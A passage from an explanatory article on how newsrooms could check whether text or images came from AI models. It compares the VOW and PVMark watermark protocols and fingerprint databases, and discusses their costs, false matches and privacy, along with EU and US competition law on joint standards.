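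Checking a 500-token text with VOW took 62 milliseconds, not counting the time to send messages. Marking text takes more computation. When the test computer wrote 32 texts at once, each token took 1.8 to 2.7 times as long as without the watermark. The watermark also lowered the model's pass rate on a coding test from 55% to 50%. To use VOW, companies would have to replace their current watermarks, since it does not work with SynthID-Text or textGrain.

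VOW has two important weaknesses. Paraphrasing substantially weakened its watermark, as it did every other watermark in the test. The newsroom also learns the colour of each word, so a dishonest user can learn the colours too and assemble a text that passes. The newsroom needs the colours to check the result without trusting the company, but a company worried about forgery will want to withhold them.

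*PVMark* (2025) addresses only the problem of a dishonest company. The company runs its ordinary detector on the memo and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly, without revealing the key. It must commit to the key in advance, so it can't disown a harmful text by testing it with a different key. The method has been adapted to SynthID-Text, so it could suit companies that already use that watermark. But the company sees the memo, and Luan and colleagues note that anyone who checks the proof must see it too.

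Neither protocol solves the problem for the photograph. VOW can hide a text because its detector handles one word at a time, but an image detector like SynthID's is a trained network that examines the whole picture.

### Searching for fingerprints

Companies could also store a fingerprint of each picture their models produce, and the newsroom would search all five collections for a match. This needs no watermark, so it could also work for code and other text that is hard to mark.

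A fingerprint can survive a lot of ordinary editing. In the image study by Fairoze and colleagues, the best fingerprints still matched most of the heavily altered copies when nobody was trying to prevent a match. A fingerprint based on a text's meaning might survive a paraphrase that destroyed the text's watermark, but it could also match a person's independent account of the same event.

Organisations already use fingerprints to find terrorist material and intimate images shared without consent. Those systems look for particular harmful items, whereas AI companies would have to fingerprint everything they generate. At one kilobyte each, fingerprints of the 180 billion images and videos that Google has marked would need 180 terabytes of storage, which a large company could easily afford.

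False matches are harder to control. If an unrelated photograph had a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any particular fingerprint, and the chances were independent, searching 180 billion fingerprints would produce at least one false match about 16% of the time. Reducing that to 0.1% would require a chance of about one in 180 trillion per comparison.

Fairoze and colleagues also point out that AI companies have no unified storage and that a central collection raises privacy concerns. Storing fingerprints instead of the pictures themselves reduces those concerns. But a company would still keep a trace of its customers' private work, and anyone with a copy of a confidential document could search for it to learn whether an AI model had written it.

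The newsroom faces a similar dilemma. It could compute the photograph's fingerprint itself and send only that, but then the fingerprinting software would have to be public, and attackers could study it. After Apple put its NeuralHash fingerprinting software on users' devices in 2021, people soon found ways to fool it. If the software stays secret, the newsroom has to send the photograph itself.

### When competitors may agree

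An agreement among five rivals raises questions of competition law. EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission's horizontal guidelines explain how it treats cooperation between competitors. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the previous guidelines gave four conditions under which a standards agreement would normally be acceptable:

- anyone can take part in setting the standard;
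- the procedure is transparent;
- nobody has to comply with the standard;
- everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An open standard for querying watermark detectors could meet all four. A private agreement requiring five large companies to use one company's watermark would probably fail at least the first and third, and smaller competitors could complain that it excluded them.

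The current guidelines are more flexible about who takes part. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright says a closed group may be less of a problem if it keeps other interested parties informed and consults them. A standard is also less likely to harm competition if it has to compete with other voluntary standards. Five companies could therefore develop a prototype among themselves if they consulted others and gave them access to the result.

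A shared service could also help the companies monitor one another. A broker would learn how often each company's marks turned up, which is a rough guide to market share, and could pass those figures to all five companies. *Antitrust*, a notice from the Flemish government's enterprise agency, VLAIO, lists precautions suggested by the Commission, including limits on what companies exchange and the use of an independent trustee. A broker could report only to the newsroom that asked, and a neutral key-holder could act as the trustee.

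US law reaches similar results. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they can punish companies that manipulate the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel conduit were not immune from antitrust liability after they packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. AI companies that wrote a watermark standard to exclude a competitor's method would also risk antitrust liability.

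There is little sign that competition law has kept AI companies from cooperating. Several of the largest already work together on C2PA and SynthID, and the reasons OpenAI gave for restricting its text detector concerned errors, not competition law. The Code's signatories are still subject to competition law, but its call for cooperation on standards makes an open standard easier to defend. Legal caution may have slowed private talks, but it would be a weak excuse for refusing to join a standard open to everyone.
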